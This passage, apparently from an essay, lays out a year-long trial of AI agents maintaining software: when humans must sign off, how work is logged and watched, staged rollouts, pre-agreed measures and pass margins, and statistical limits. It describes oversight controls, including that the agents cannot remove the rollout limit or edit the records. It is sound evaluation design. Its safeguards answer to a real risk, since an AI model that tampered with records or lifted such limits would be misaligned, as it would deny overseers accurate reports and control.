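- the law or a contract requires a person to sign something
- a fault is about to endanger someone or cost more than an agreed amount, such as $10,000.

Maintainers record the time they spent, what they did and what they had to know. An independent engineer also watches for emergencies, so the trial doesn't depend entirely on a maintainer noticing them. Each new version goes to a small share of customers first, and the agents can't remove that limit or edit the records.

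The companies may switch to newer models during the year, as real customers would, as long as they record the date and don't time the switch to rescue a failing program.

Everyone should agree on the measures before the trial starts:

| Part of the job | Measure |
|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Share that an outside panel considers correctly handled within two working days |
| Fixing faults | Share of fixes that need no further repair within 90 days |
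| Security response | Days from a private report to a release that removes the danger |
| Compatibility promises | Changes that broke something for a user without warning |
| Releases | Share that had to be withdrawn |
| Refusing changes | Share of accepted and refused requests on which the panel agrees, without knowing who decided |
| Answering for failures | Money paid out, and people's hours spent settling complaints |

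The evaluator also has to set the margins in advance. The agents might pass if they do no more than five percentage points worse on each of the shares, cause no more harm to customers overall, and need less than 5% of the hours the maintainers used to work. Each part should be judged separately, because in an average a thousand quick replies could outweigh a leak of everybody's bookings.

At the end of the year, engineers who have not seen any of the programs make the same ten changes to both programs in each pair, using the same agents. The evaluator compares the hours they take and the faults they introduce. The comparison would reveal designs like the 14 separate discounts, which might have caused no trouble during the year.

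Six programs are too few to estimate the rate of rare disasters with much precision. If the agents work for a combined six years without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one every two years for each program, at 95% confidence. The trial could detect a large fall in quality or a large saving in hours, but a hospital or a bank would need far more evidence before acting on the result.

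It would also leave one advantage in place, because people who know the programs can still be reached by phone. For any program that passes, the evaluator should therefore run a second year in which the person on call is a competent engineer who has never seen the program. The old maintainers remain available for real emergencies, but calling them counts as a failure. If nobody calls Ines during two tariff changes and a scanner breakdown, the finance director will have a much better argument.
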